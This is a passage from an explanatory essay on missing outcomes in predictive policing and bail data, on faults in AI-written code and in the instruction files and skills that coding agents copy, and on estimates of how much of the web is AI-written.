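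The ban might well have happened without Copilot. Cooke found that the police's spoken briefing on 16 October did not repeat the errors in the letter, although he assumed the commanders had them in mind. There was also real intelligence about tension in Birmingham, including threats against the visiting fans. But the chair had promised that the meeting on 24 October would look at the matter afresh, based on the written report. By then, the report was supporting a decision the group had already announced.

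The errors then spread within the force. One officer told Cooke that the force had based its main messages to the media on the October report. The source of the West Ham claim was no longer clear. In December, the chief constable told the committee that the claim came from "social media scraping". In January, he said that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. Six days later, he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot, but criticised him for not finding out.

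The committee also found that the advisory group had not challenged the police enough, although accounts of the events in Amsterdam were public. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is now investigating the former chief constable, three officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC has not yet reached its findings.

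### Outcomes that nobody observes

Because the Maccabi supporters stayed away, nobody knows what they would have done in Birmingham. If a police force later trained a model on past matches to predict which visiting fans will cause trouble, the record for this match would contain a high risk rating, a ban and no disorder by away fans. A careless analyst could mistake this for evidence that bans work or that these fans are peaceful.

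Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. A label is the answer attached to an example in a model's training data, such as "disorder" or "no disorder". When an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe, only some cases have labels, and those cases are usually not a random sample. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail as its main example. A judge can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only by releasing him.

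The gap is most misleading when the decision-maker knew something the data omit. For example, a judge might release young defendants only if their parents come to the hearing. If most of those released return for trial, but the court's database doesn't record whether parents came, a model trained on it would learn that young defendants are reliable. It might then recommend releasing all of them, including those whose parents stayed at home. More data of the same kind would make the model more confident without correcting the error.

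Researchers can recover some of the missing outcomes when cases are assigned to judges at random. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared strict and lenient judges in New York City who saw similar defendants. The lenient judges released many people whom strict judges would have jailed, so the researchers could see how those people behaved after release. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, had an algorithm pick the riskiest to jail until it matched a strict judge's release rate, and then checked how the rest had behaved. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce crime, which here mainly meant failing to return to court, by up to 24.7% without jailing more people. The method does not measure outcomes for defendants whom even the most lenient judge would have jailed.

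Some systems are trained on decisions instead of what happened afterwards. When a model is trained to predict what an official would decide, each past decision serves as the correct answer, so a ban based on false claims counts as much as a sound one. The housing office's policy also hides outcomes. Once the software has deleted the older files, a study of how often staff open them would show no use of files from six years ago, even if staff still needed them.

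### The urn model of predictive policing

Missing outcomes do more damage when a system keeps learning from the results of its own decisions. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software uses past crime records to suggest where to send patrols. In *To Predict and Serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran the PredPol algorithm on drug crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have concentrated patrols in neighbourhoods with many Black and low-income residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was much more evenly spread across the city.

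Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018) explained the mechanism mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. They modelled the software as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each of two neighbourhoods, here called North and South. The process has four steps.

1. Each day, the software draws a ball at random and puts it back.
2. The police patrol the neighbourhood that matches the ball.
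3. If the patrol discovers a crime, the software adds another ball of the same colour.
4. The next day's draw uses the updated urn.

The patrol can't discover a crime in the neighbourhood it didn't visit, so only one colour can gain a ball on any day.

In a simple example, two neighbourhoods have equal crime, and a patrol always finds one incident. The urn starts with six North balls and four South balls because the police used to spend more time in North. The first patrol has a 60% chance of going to North. If it does, North's share of the balls rises to 7 out of 11, or 64%. Otherwise the share falls to 6 out of 11, or 55%. Weighted by their chances, the two outcomes average exactly 60%, and the expected share stays at 60% on every later day. On average, then, new data never move the share towards the correct figure of 50%. In individual runs, the share drifts up or down and then settles.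 North permanently gets more than half of the patrols in about three runs out of four, and South does in the rest.

Now suppose that crime does differ a little. A patrol finds a crime on 60% of days in North and 50% of days in South, and the urn starts with five balls of each colour. If *p* is North's current share of the balls, North gains a ball with probability 0.6*p* and South with probability 0.5(1 − *p*). North's share of the new balls is therefore

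0.6*p* / (0.6*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*)).

This is larger than *p* whenever *p* is between 0 and 1, so North's share is larger in each round of new data than in the existing data. In the long run, its share approaches 100%, even though North would account for only about 55% of the crime that equal patrols would find.

If we ignore chance variation, North's share reaches 60% after about five months of daily patrols and 70% after about five and a half years, but takes more than 13,000 years to reach 90%. If a patrol in South found a crime on only 30% of days, North would reach 90% in a little over two years. Several patrols a day would shorten these times. For a real police force, the size of the gap between the neighbourhoods and the number of updates are therefore more relevant than the theorem that one neighbourhood eventually gets every patrol.

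Ensign and colleagues proposed a correction that changes only the data going into the software. When a patrol discovers a crime, the software draws a second ball and adds a new one only if the two draws differ in colour. A discovery in a heavily patrolled neighbourhood is therefore less likely to add a ball. North gains a ball with probability 0.6*p*(1 − *p*) and South with probability 0.5*p*(1 − *p*). Both share the factor *p*(1 − *p*), so the new balls arrive in a ratio of 6 to 5, whatever the urn contained.

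| North's current share | North's share of new balls, original urn | North's share of new balls, corrected urn | Days that add a ball, original urn | Days that add a ball, corrected urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54.5% | 54.5% | 55% | 27.5% |
| 70% | 73.7% | 54.5% | 57% | 23.1% |
| 90% | 91.5% | 54.5% | 59% | 9.9% |

As the last column shows, the correction throws away most of the data, especially when the urn is already lopsided and new information is needed. It also can't help if the software has stopped sending patrols to South altogether. Even a corrected urn only matches patrols to discovered crime, and a city might prefer to send officers where they prevent the most harm.

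### What later research found

PredPol's developers objected that their product did not use drug arrests. It used data on crimes such as burglary and car theft, which victims usually report whether or not a patrol is nearby. Ensign and colleagues showed that in the urn model, reports from residents weaken the feedback but don't remove it without the correction.

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (2018), by Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, gave the developers some support. It used a field trial in Los Angeles that randomly assigned days to patrol maps made by the algorithm or by police analysts. The share of arrests from each racial or ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two. Brantingham and Mohler had helped to found PredPol. Because the analysts used the same police records as the algorithm, the comparison can't show whether those records were already skewed.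 A trial of limited length is also a poor test for a process that builds up over years.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) questioned whether victims' reports are a safe substitute for patrol and arrest data. In *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems*, they simulated a predictive policing system for Bogotá, Colombia, using survey data on how often victims in each district report crimes. The system used no patrol or arrest data, but its labels still depended on which victims went to the police, so it sent too few officers to districts where victims rarely report crimes.

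The predictions themselves may have been poor. In 2023, *The Markup*, a news site, checked 23,631 of the company's predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 1 in 200 matched a crime that someone later reported. Los Angeles had stopped using the software in 2020. The urn model is a proof that a runaway loop can happen, and simulations support it, but none of these studies followed a police force long enough to observe one.

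Newer research deals more with the missing labels than with the urn. In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025) returned to New York's bail courts and again used the near-random assignment of judges to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Algorithms corrected with these estimates treated defendants of different races alike when their underlying behaviour was the same, and also made more accurate predictions. Both improved because the discrimination and the inaccuracy came partly from the missing labels, although fairer models are often assumed to be less accurate.

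The method needs many decision-makers who differ in strictness and receive similar cases, so it can't be used in a town with one housing manager or a country that bans one set of football fans. The alternative is to make some decisions at random. The US tax agency audits a small random sample of returns so that it also learns about taxpayers who look honest. These audits burden people who have done nothing to attract them, and few officials would release defendants or admit football fans at random. Random selection would be easy for old complaint files. The regulation already requires the housing office to keep them all, but without that rule the office could keep a random tenth for two extra years and count how many anyone asks for.

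## AI-written code and instruction files in software projects

Software projects record their changes in more detail than courts or housing offices do, so researchers can follow a fault from the day it enters the code. Developers keep a project's code in a repository and save each set of changes as a commit, which records the author, the date and the lines changed. Merging adds proposed commits to the project's main version, so whoever merges an AI-written change approves it. On GitHub, a site where people share code, anyone can fork a public repository, or copy all of it into their own account.

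A project can use outside code by listing a package's name and version as a dependency, which a tool then downloads. When the package's maintainers fix a fault, the project gets the fix by moving to the new version. Developers can also copy the code. *File-Level Copying Is an Implicit Dependency in Open Source* (2026) explains that the new project becomes responsible for a copied file but has no version number or update channel to show when the file needs attention.

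### Faulty code from Stack Overflow

Developers copied faulty code long before models could write it. Many took short examples, called snippets, from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues searched 1,305,820 Android apps for 1,161 insecure snippets from the site. They found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of the apps, and 97.9% of those apps contained at least one insecure snippet. Some snippets did not properly check the certificate that proves a server's identity. An app with this flaw still connects and works, so a developer who tests it sees nothing wrong.

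Snippets can also be sound when someone posts them and become faulty later. *Toxic Code Snippets on Stack Overflow* (Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues, 2018) reports strong evidence that people had copied 153 snippets from open-source projects into their answers. For 100 of these snippets, the project had since changed its code but the answer still showed the old version. Ten of the old versions had faults that made them harmful to reuse.

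### Issues in AI-written commits

In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 AI-written commits and checked what later happened to the faults in them.

1. They searched repositories with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of a "like") for commits whose records name an AI tool, for example as a co-author.
2. They ran static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in code without running it, on each changed file from before and after the commit.
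3. They counted an issue as introduced by the commit only if it was new and on a line that the commit had changed.
4. They looked for the same issue in the repository's latest version.

Liu and colleagues found 6,699 repositories with commits from 29 AI tools. Of these, 6,412 had commits from the five most common tools, and 6,299 of those had commits that they could analyse. The paper's results come from these 6,299 repositories.

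The commits introduced 484,366 issues. Only 9.1% of commits introduced any, but those that did had an average of more than 17.

| Type of issue | Typical example | Issues introduced | Share of all issues | Share of commits affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code smell | A variable that nothing uses | 432,748 | 89.3% | 8.5% |
| Correctness | A variable that the code uses but never defines | 28,931 | 6.0% | 0.5% |
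| Security | A file path built in a potentially unsafe way | 22,687 | 4.7% | 1.7% |

Most of these issues probably do little harm. A code smell makes code harder to understand or maintain, but the program usually still runs correctly. The security category includes patterns that are safe now but would become dangerous if someone changed the surrounding code. Two of the researchers also checked 99 issues by hand and judged about 14% to be false alarms.

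Some code smells are more serious than an unused variable. In the web-archiving program ArchiveBox, Claude Code wrote code that ignored every error while loading data, so a damaged file would have produced no warning. Somebody fixed it within hours. In another project, the agent Devin used a variable that did not exist, which made the program fail whenever it reached that line. The maintainer fixed it after 42 days.

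Of the 464,900 issues that Liu and colleagues could track, 105,364 (22.7%) were still in the latest version. The share hardly depended on age, at 21.3% for issues less than three months old and 22.8% for those more than nine months old. Most issues probably disappear within weeks and the rest tend to stay, since removal at a steady rate would have left a much smaller share of the older ones. However, the older commits also came from different projects and earlier tools.

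An issue counts as gone if a developer deleted or rewrote the whole file, even if nobody noticed the issue. Liu and colleagues searched every branch of each repository, including side versions that the project may never have merged, so some issues may never have reached the main version. They correctly classified issues as present or gone in about 85% of the cases they checked by hand, so 22.7% is a rough figure.

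### How human-written code compares

Liu and colleagues did not measure human-written code, so their results can't show that AI writes worse code than people. Many developers use AI without leaving a trace in the commit, so a supposedly human sample would contain an unknown amount of AI code. They cite Tufano and colleagues, who found that people also introduce code smells in ordinary work and leave them in place for a long time.

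The same AI-written commits also removed 439,817 existing code smells, slightly more than they introduced. But they introduced about three security issues for every two they removed. AI tools seem good at routine tidying and less reliable where a change depends on how the whole program behaves.

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a comparison. It matches 806 repositories whose developers had adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with 1,380 similar repositories that had not adopted it, and compares how the two groups changed between January 2024 and August 2025. (Liu and colleagues cite an earlier version of the study, which had 807 Cursor repositories.)

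In the first month after adoption, developers added three to five times as many lines of code as expected, but the gain disappeared after two months. There were also lasting side effects: static analysis warnings rose by 30%, and code complexity, a measure of how hard code is to follow, rose by about 42%.

Much of this increase came from the larger amount of code. Once He and colleagues accounted for each project's size, Cursor had no significant effect on the number of warnings. Complexity was still 9% higher, which suggests that the AI-written code was somewhat harder to follow than what developers would otherwise have written. Some of the comparison projects were probably using other AI tools, so the study compares Cursor with the usual practice of the time, not with purely human work. The models have also improved a great deal since then.

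The extra volume may affect review more than the quality of each line does. If a team's output triples but its reviewers' hours stay the same, each line gets a third as much attention, even if faults are no more common than before.

Static analysis would not catch the housing office's five-year retention period, because 5 is a valid setting in the archive software. A test would catch the mistake only if its author had looked up the regulation. If the author took the expected value from the policy, the test would fail when somebody corrected the number to seven.

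### Instruction files as procedure

He and colleagues dated each project's adoption of Cursor from the first commit of a file with instructions for the agent on working in that project. Most coding agents now use such instruction files. Some, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, describe the whole project, and the agent receives them with every task. Others, called skills, each cover one kind of task. A skill is a folder with a text file of instructions and sometimes small programs. The agent receives a short description of each skill and loads the full instructions when the skill appears to fit the task.

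Skills spread quickly after Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. *GitSkills* (Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues, 2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public repositories in July 2026. Just over half were exact copies of another file in the collection. Skills have no central registry, so developers reuse them by copying the folder.

Instruction files contain the kind of material an office would put in a staff manual. *@skills* (2026) lists procedures for releasing software, checklists for reviewing code and conventions for testing it. Developers sometimes put instructions that only a few tasks need in a general file. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports 29 confirmed cases of this, most often with instructions about testing. In one project, the agent received the steps for supporting a new operating system with every task.

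Agents generally follow these files. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) recorded which tools agents used while fixing problems in real projects. The agents used uv, a program that installs Python packages, an average of 1.6 times per task when the instruction file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Unlike the experienced clerk in the first town, an agent has no old habit that would keep it from following a wrong instruction.

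An instruction file can also reintroduce an error that someone has already fixed. Suppose the contractor who maintains the town's archive software keeps an instruction file that lists the retention period for complaint files as five years. A developer notices the wrong number in one program and changes it to seven. The next time an agent adds a feature, it reads the instruction file and writes five again.

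### The react-codeshift package

The best-traced fault in instruction files is the name of a software package that did not exist. Eriksen, who works for the security software vendor Aikido, describes in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* how he found the name while searching GitHub for commands that call missing packages.

The package was called react-codeshift. Two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, help developers update old code, including code written for React, a popular library for building web pages. Eriksen concluded that a model had merged the two names. He traced the merged name to a commit of 17 October 2025, which added 47 AI-generated skills to a public repository with no apparent human review. At least two of the skills contained instructions for agents to run react-codeshift.

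By 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the name. About 100 were forks that still had the file in the same folder, and one user had copied it into more than 30 of their repositories. Some people had rearranged the folders, and someone had translated the skill into Japanese. The matching folders and text are good evidence that the file was copied, whereas the many versions of the invented Williamson article suggested that it had been invented repeatedly.

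The number of repositories overstates how many people chose to use the skill. Forking copies an entire repository, so someone who wanted one of the other skills also received the two faulty ones and may never have opened them. In the earlier formula, R was very high for the original file and close to zero for most of its copies, as with the conference template containing the Van der Geer reference.

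On 14 January, Eriksen published an empty package under the name on npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages. It had about 74 downloads on the first day, then one to four a day over the next five days, for a total of 12 in those five days. According to Eriksen, a previously missing package normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from automated scanners and sites that mirror the registry, and none after that. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents that were following the skill. This is plausible, but download counts don't show who or what downloaded the package, and 12 is a small number.

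Eriksen called the spread "viral, but shallow". He found no major repositories or projects with many stars among the 237, and nobody was harmed.

Somebody appears to have corrected the original skill within two months. Snyk's *react-modernization* (2026), a security audit dated 7 March, describes commands that run the real jscodeshift. But SkillsCat's *react-modernization*, an undated page in a directory of skills, shows a copy from another repository that still contains instructions for agents to run react-codeshift. The copy also has the correct name before and after the wrong one, but a reader could have noticed the mismatch only by suspecting that the two names should be the same.

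### Copies that miss corrections

Outdated copies like this one are typical of skills. *Skill Constellations* (Seddik, 2026) used commit histories to reconstruct when each skill arrived in each repository and where it probably came from, covering 2,193,119 arrivals. Only 20.9% of copies adopted a later edit to their source. For copies of ordinary code files, Seddik cites a rate of 47% to 84% for security fixes. The comparison is somewhat unfair to skills, because many edits are not corrections and an owner may have good reason to keep the older version. Still, when someone corrects a skill at its source, most copies will probably stay unchanged.

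Copying was also uneven. Almost two thirds of the repositories shared no skill with any other, while a small number of repositories were the source of nearly all copies. People usually copied whole catalogues of skills at once, as they did with the 47 skills that Eriksen traced. Some chains were much longer than the one he traced. One skill with web design guidelines reached 972 repositories through 12 generations of copies.

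Seddik's method is better at dating a copy than at identifying its author. In folders where an installation program had recorded the true source, the reconstructed date was within a week of the recorded date in 94.6% of cases, but the method identified the recorded source in only 26.7%. It usually identified a catalogue that had passed the skill on. Knowing the distributor may be more useful for stopping a fault, since most people get their copies from distributors.

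A repository's star count is a poor guide to how much its high-risk skills will be copied. A skill counts as high-risk if it can do things like run programs, whether or not anyone wrote it with bad intent. Seddik trained a model on copying before April 2026 and tested it on the months that followed. Reviewing the 100 repositories the model ranked highest and removing their high-risk skills would have prevented 14.9% of later adoptions of such skills, compared with 0.5% for the 100 repositories with the most stars. Even the best possible choice of repositories would have prevented only about a quarter, because roughly half of the later adoptions involved new skills.

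### Whether AI-written instruction files help

Several coding agents have a command that makes the agent write its own instruction file for a project. Gloaguen and colleagues tested these files with four agents on 300 tasks from well-known projects and 138 from smaller ones. The AI-written files made no significant difference to the share of tasks the agents solved, but raised the cost by more than 20%, because the agents ran more tests and read more files. Files written by a project's developers did slightly better than AI-written ones.

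Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, reached a similar result with newer evidence from 288 runs of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The agents failed mostly because the programming was hard, which no description of the project could help with, and rarely because they lacked information about the project. The test covered only 17 tasks, so it rules out effects larger than 10 to 15 percentage points but not smaller ones.

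Skills have larger effects, both good and bad. In *SkillsBench* (2026), skills that people had selected and edited helped every combination of model and agent software, but agents that wrote their own skills just before a task did worse than with none. Skills improved automatically by the method in *Skill∞* (2026) outperformed the human-curated ones. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), researchers turned a strong model's verified runs into skills and gave them to other models. Most of those models then solved more tasks.

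| Study | Origin of the instructions | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Gloaguen and colleagues | AI, from reading the project | 0.5% and 2% lower on the two sets of tasks, neither significant |
| Gloaguen and colleagues | The project's developers | 2.4% higher, not significant |
| *SkillsBench* | AI, just before the task | 8.1 to 11.5 points lower |
| *SkillsBench* | Curated by people | 18.2 to 24.8 points higher |
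| *Skill∞* | AI, without the improvement method | 42.9%, against 45.5% with no skill |
| *Skill∞* | Curated by people | 56.4%, against 45.5% |
| *Skill∞* | AI, with the improvement method | 60.7%, against 45.5% |
| *Learning by Doing*, banking tasks | AI, from verified runs | From 13.1–46.4% to 21.6–52.8%, depending on the model |

Whether AI or a person wrote the instructions seems to matter less than whether anyone checked them against results. Instructions that agents wrote without such a check made little difference or did harm, while the skills in *Learning by Doing* came from runs whose outcome the researchers had verified. This is a pattern across studies that used different models and tasks, and none of them tested it. If the pattern holds, copying a verified skill is as useful as copying the housing office's lawsuit clause.

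A good test score doesn't show that every line is right. A skill for updating React code might help an agent with most tasks but still contain one command that calls a missing package. The agent may never need that command during the test, or may get an error and find another tool. The skill would still score high, and people would copy it with the faulty line included.

### Default libraries and languages

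A model makes many choices that its instructions leave open, such as which programming language or library (a collection of ready-made code) to use. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models from 2024 and earlier, each on 525 Python tasks that did not name a library. All eight relied heavily on the same three libraries, led by NumPy, which is used for numerical work. In up to 45% of tasks, depending on the model, the model's answer used NumPy although the reference solution did not.

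Each model used 32 to 39 different libraries over the whole set. Twist and colleagues consider this a lack of diversity, but the reference solutions used only 34, so the models' range was about normal for these tasks. The evidence that the models overused a few libraries is stronger than the evidence that their range was too narrow.

Twist and colleagues also asked the models to write the starting code for five new projects in which speed or control over memory was important, including a trading platform that had to react quickly. The models used Python in 58% of cases, although it is relatively slow and poorly suited to such work. They never used Rust, a faster language designed to prevent memory errors. When asked which languages would be best for these projects, the models often gave rankings that didn't match the languages they had used. A developer who asks a model whether Python is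 suitable may therefore get good advice, then get code from the same model that doesn't follow it.

These models are now old. Liu and colleagues mention a more recent project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines of Rust to a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run. Newer models can clearly write Rust at length, but a person may have chosen the language, so the example is weak evidence of which language they use by default.

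A model's preference for NumPy is a quirk but often a sound default, because most Python programmers know the library and can maintain code that uses it. Choosing Python for a fast trading platform is closer to an error. Both choices become harder to change as a project grows. Replacing a library on the first day means editing a line or two, but a year later hundreds of files may depend on it, and agents that extend the project will normally keep using it. Public code is also used to train new models, and Twist and colleagues worry that this could make the models' favourites even more dominant. However, their experiments measured what models wrote in tests, not which libraries real projects adopted.

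Developers can easily override a model's default if they do it early. The agents in Gloaguen and colleagues' tests regularly used uv when an instruction file mentioned it, but almost never otherwise. But a developer has to know there is a choice before writing such an instruction. Someone who asks a model for a trading platform without knowing that the programming language affects its speed is likely to accept whichever language the model picks.

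## How much of the web is AI-written

Web pages are the largest source of text for training language models. Many of these pages come from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has archived the public web since 2008. How much a new model learns from older models' writing depends partly on how much of the archive is AI-written.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of eligible web pages in August 2026 contained text that a model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. Estimates in other studies range from 9% to 50%, mostly because the studies count different things.

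### Five million pages from Common Crawl

Common Crawl copies part of the public web about once a month. Visokay and colleagues used all 71 snapshots from January 2019 to August 2026 and treated each the same way.

1. They ranked the domains (such as wordpress.org) by PageRank, which gives a domain a higher score if many important domains link to it, and divided the ranking into six tiers.
2. They drew 20,000 domains, including all of the roughly 900 in the top tier, and picked pages at random within each domain.
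3. They kept pages with at least 500 characters of main text, or about 80 English words. This rule removes login pages and menus, and 58% of the pages in the archive pass it.
4. They ran AI detectors on the text.
5. They estimated the AI share for each group of similar pages and weighted it by the number of such pages in the snapshot.

The sample contains 5,118,347 pages from 505,974 domains. The top tier has only 2.7% of the eligible pages but makes up a much larger part of the sample, so the researchers weighted each group by its share of a snapshot's eligible pages. A group with 1% of those pages contributes 1% of the estimate, however many of its pages they sampled.

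An open version of the Pangram detector, trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing, scored every page. A second detector, Binoculars, scored the pages that contained English. Binoculars measures how predictable a text is to a language model, so it can mistake very familiar human text for AI writing. A system built on Binoculars in *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) classed a site hosting the Bible as machine-written, because models have often seen the Bible in training.

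### Correcting for detector error

A detector flags some human pages by mistake and misses some AI pages. Its sensitivity is the share of AI pages it flags, and its specificity is the share of human pages it doesn't flag.

Visokay and colleagues measured the open Pangram detector's false alarms on 30 control snapshots from before 2022, when ChatGPT did not exist and almost every flag had to be an error. They had set the detector to flag 1% of human text in a standard English test set, but it flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. False alarms clustered within domains, which suggests that site layouts often triggered them. The newer commercial version, Pangram 4, flagged only two of the 20,100 control pages it checked, and the open version had flagged neither, so the open version's flags were errors rather than early machine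 writing.

Sensitivity is harder to measure, because nobody has a set of ordinary web pages known to be AI-written. The researchers instead used test collections of labelled AI text, where the open detector caught about 72% of the English text but only 36% of the text in other languages.

If both rates are known, correcting for them is simple. The flagged pages are the AI pages that the detector catches plus the human pages that it flags by mistake:

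flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives a formula known as the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a detector with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 24% of pages, the true share of AI-written pages is (0.24 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 24%. If it flags 4%, the true share is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 1%.

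| Out of 10,000 pages | When it flags 24% | When it flags 4% |
|---|---|---|
| AI pages that it flags | 2,172 | 103 |
| Human pages that it flags | 228 | 297 |
| AI pages that it misses | 242 | 12 |
| True number of AI pages | 2,414 | 115 |

When 24% of pages are flagged, the false alarms and the missed pages almost cancel out. When 4% are flagged, nearly three quarters of the flags are false alarms. Early estimates also depend heavily on the exact specificity. If it were 0.96 instead of 0.97, a flagged share of 4% would mean no AI text at all, and if it were 0.98, the true share would be 2.3%. The same changes would move the later estimate only to 23% or 25%. Uncorrected figures from 2022 and 2023 therefore probably overstated how much AI text there was, which makes the growth since then look smaller than it was. In this example, the flagged share rises sixfold while the true share rises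 about 21-fold.

Visokay and colleagues' statistical model follows the same logic, but lets specificity vary with a page's language, length, tier and type of domain. Its final estimate is 23.6%, with a range of 22.9% to 24.4% that accounts for uncertainty in both error rates.

The range is too narrow because the researchers assumed that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. They have no later pages they can assume are human-written, so they can't tell directly whether more flags mean more AI text or more false alarms. False alarms could have become more common if, for example, people have started to write more like models. In a small pilot that let the false-alarm rate keep changing, the estimate for the latest snapshots fell to between 9% and 22%, depending on how freely the rate could change, and the data could not show which version was right. When the researchers assumed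 that the error rates had not changed, the estimate rose to 27.7%, but that version fitted the data much worse.

The second detector, Binoculars, also helped less than its test results had suggested. The statistical model estimated that Binoculars was little better than chance on real web pages, and in recent snapshots Binoculars flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Pangram flagged, so the estimate is in practice based on Pangram alone. The model also puts the AI share at about 2% in December 2021, most of which is probably remaining false positives. "About a quarter" is a fair summary of the evidence, but the estimate's first decimal place means little.

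### Where the AI text is

| Eligible pages in August 2026 | Estimated share with AI text |
|---|---|
| Most central tier of domains | 11.6% |
| Least central tier | 27.5% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .net | 20.4% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| English and another language | 20.2% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| Under 150 words | 15.2% |
| 300 words or more | 30.2% |

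The most central tier includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive, Harvard and the European Union. The least central tiers consist mostly of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. When Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of language, length and type of domain, the AI-written share was still 11.1% in the most central tier and 26.7% in the least central, so differences in that mix don't explain the gap.

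The two least central tiers of sites account for 78.8% of the growth in AI text since December 2021, mainly because they have 70.5% of the eligible pages. AI text has also grown faster there, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 elsewhere.

Readers probably see AI text less often than page counts suggest. A domain's PageRank can be read as the share of time someone clicking links at random would spend there, and the top tier of domains has about 30% of all PageRank. Combining each tier's share with Visokay and colleagues' findings on its AI text suggests that this person would find AI text on roughly 16% to 21% of pages.

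The language figures are less certain than the others because only the open Pangram detector scored the pages without English, and it misses most AI text in other languages. The estimated AI-written share of these pages ranged from 13.3% to 18.4%, depending on the researchers' assumptions about specificity, sensitivity and the shape of the trend. English-only pages had a higher share under every set of assumptions.

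### Whether institutions are the main channel

Most web pages with AI text come from outside institutions. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled English-language pages from Common Crawl. Their 2026 snapshots contained 41,116 .com pages but only 1,571 .edu and 669 .gov pages. If Visokay and colleagues' rates apply to these pages, there are about 90 .com pages with AI text for each one on .edu or .gov.

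Much of the rest seems to be commercial. He and Govindan classified whole sites by examining 15 pages from each, and found that at least 20.9% of the sites in Common Crawl from January to July 2026 were mostly machine-written, compared with 2.0% in late 2022. These sites were more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to belong to organisations or individuals. Many shared an owner. A person who generates hundreds of pages to attract customers may never read them, so most AI text in a crawl has probably not gone through anything like the manager's approval.

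The evidence on government pages is thin. In Bestvater and colleagues' 2026 sample, five .gov pages (0.76%) showed signs of AI. Visokay and colleagues' estimate is far higher, at 5.8%, up from 2.5% in early 2024. But the open Pangram detector wrongly flagged 3.4% of English .gov pages from before 2022. If its error rates stayed the same, more than two in five of its flags on .gov pages would be false alarms.

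Domain names are also an imperfect guide to institutions. American governments use .gov, but German ministries and French towns don't. Company policies, consultants' reports and the corporate press releases that Liang and colleagues studied are usually on .com sites. Many standing procedures never appear on a public page. Common Crawl can't reach a hospital's internal templates or anything else behind a login. Visokay and colleagues counted only web pages, so they would have missed a policy that a council posted as a PDF.

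Institutional pages can be a small share of the web but a large share of what it contains on one subject. For example, only a few dozen pages mention how long a town must keep complaint files, and most are from towns and their advisers. An error that spread among those pages would hardly affect the 24%, but it could determine what a new model writes about complaint files. Institutional pages matter less for widely discussed subjects, because many other pages cover them. Developers also filter the pages they collect, so a training corpus differs from a crawl.

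### Why other estimates differ

The highest estimates are for new material. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, a May 2026 report by the marketing firm Graphite, sampled 55,400 English articles from Common Crawl. The share that was mainly AI-generated reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years, but has stayed close to 50% since early 2025. Graphite averaged the results of three detectors, each of which wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT.

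Dolezal, Alam and colleagues also studied new material in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026). For each page they sampled, they tested the longest paragraph in the first copy saved by the Internet Archive. By mid-2025, about 35% of the new pages were AI-generated or AI-assisted. Their sample included many kinds of page besides articles, which may explain why the figure is lower than Graphite's.

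An archive contains old pages as well as new ones, so its AI share is lower than the share among new pages and can keep rising after that share has levelled off. If a fraction *r* of the archive is new or rewritten each year, a share *f* of this material contains AI text, and the share for the whole archive is *s*, then *s* grows by about

*r*(*f* − *s*)

a year. Visokay and colleagues' estimates for English-only pages rose from about 16% in January 2025 to 33% in August 2026, or 10.8 percentage points a year. If *f* is 50%, as Graphite's results suggest, about two fifths of the English pages would have to be new or rewritten each year to produce this growth.

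That is a lot of turnover. Growth should also slow as *s* approaches *f*, but Visokay and colleagues found that it sped up. Articles are only part of the web, so AI text may still be spreading quickly in product descriptions and other pages that Graphite left out. Site owners may also be using AI to rewrite old pages. Some of the acceleration may also not be real, since a rise in false alarms would look the same.

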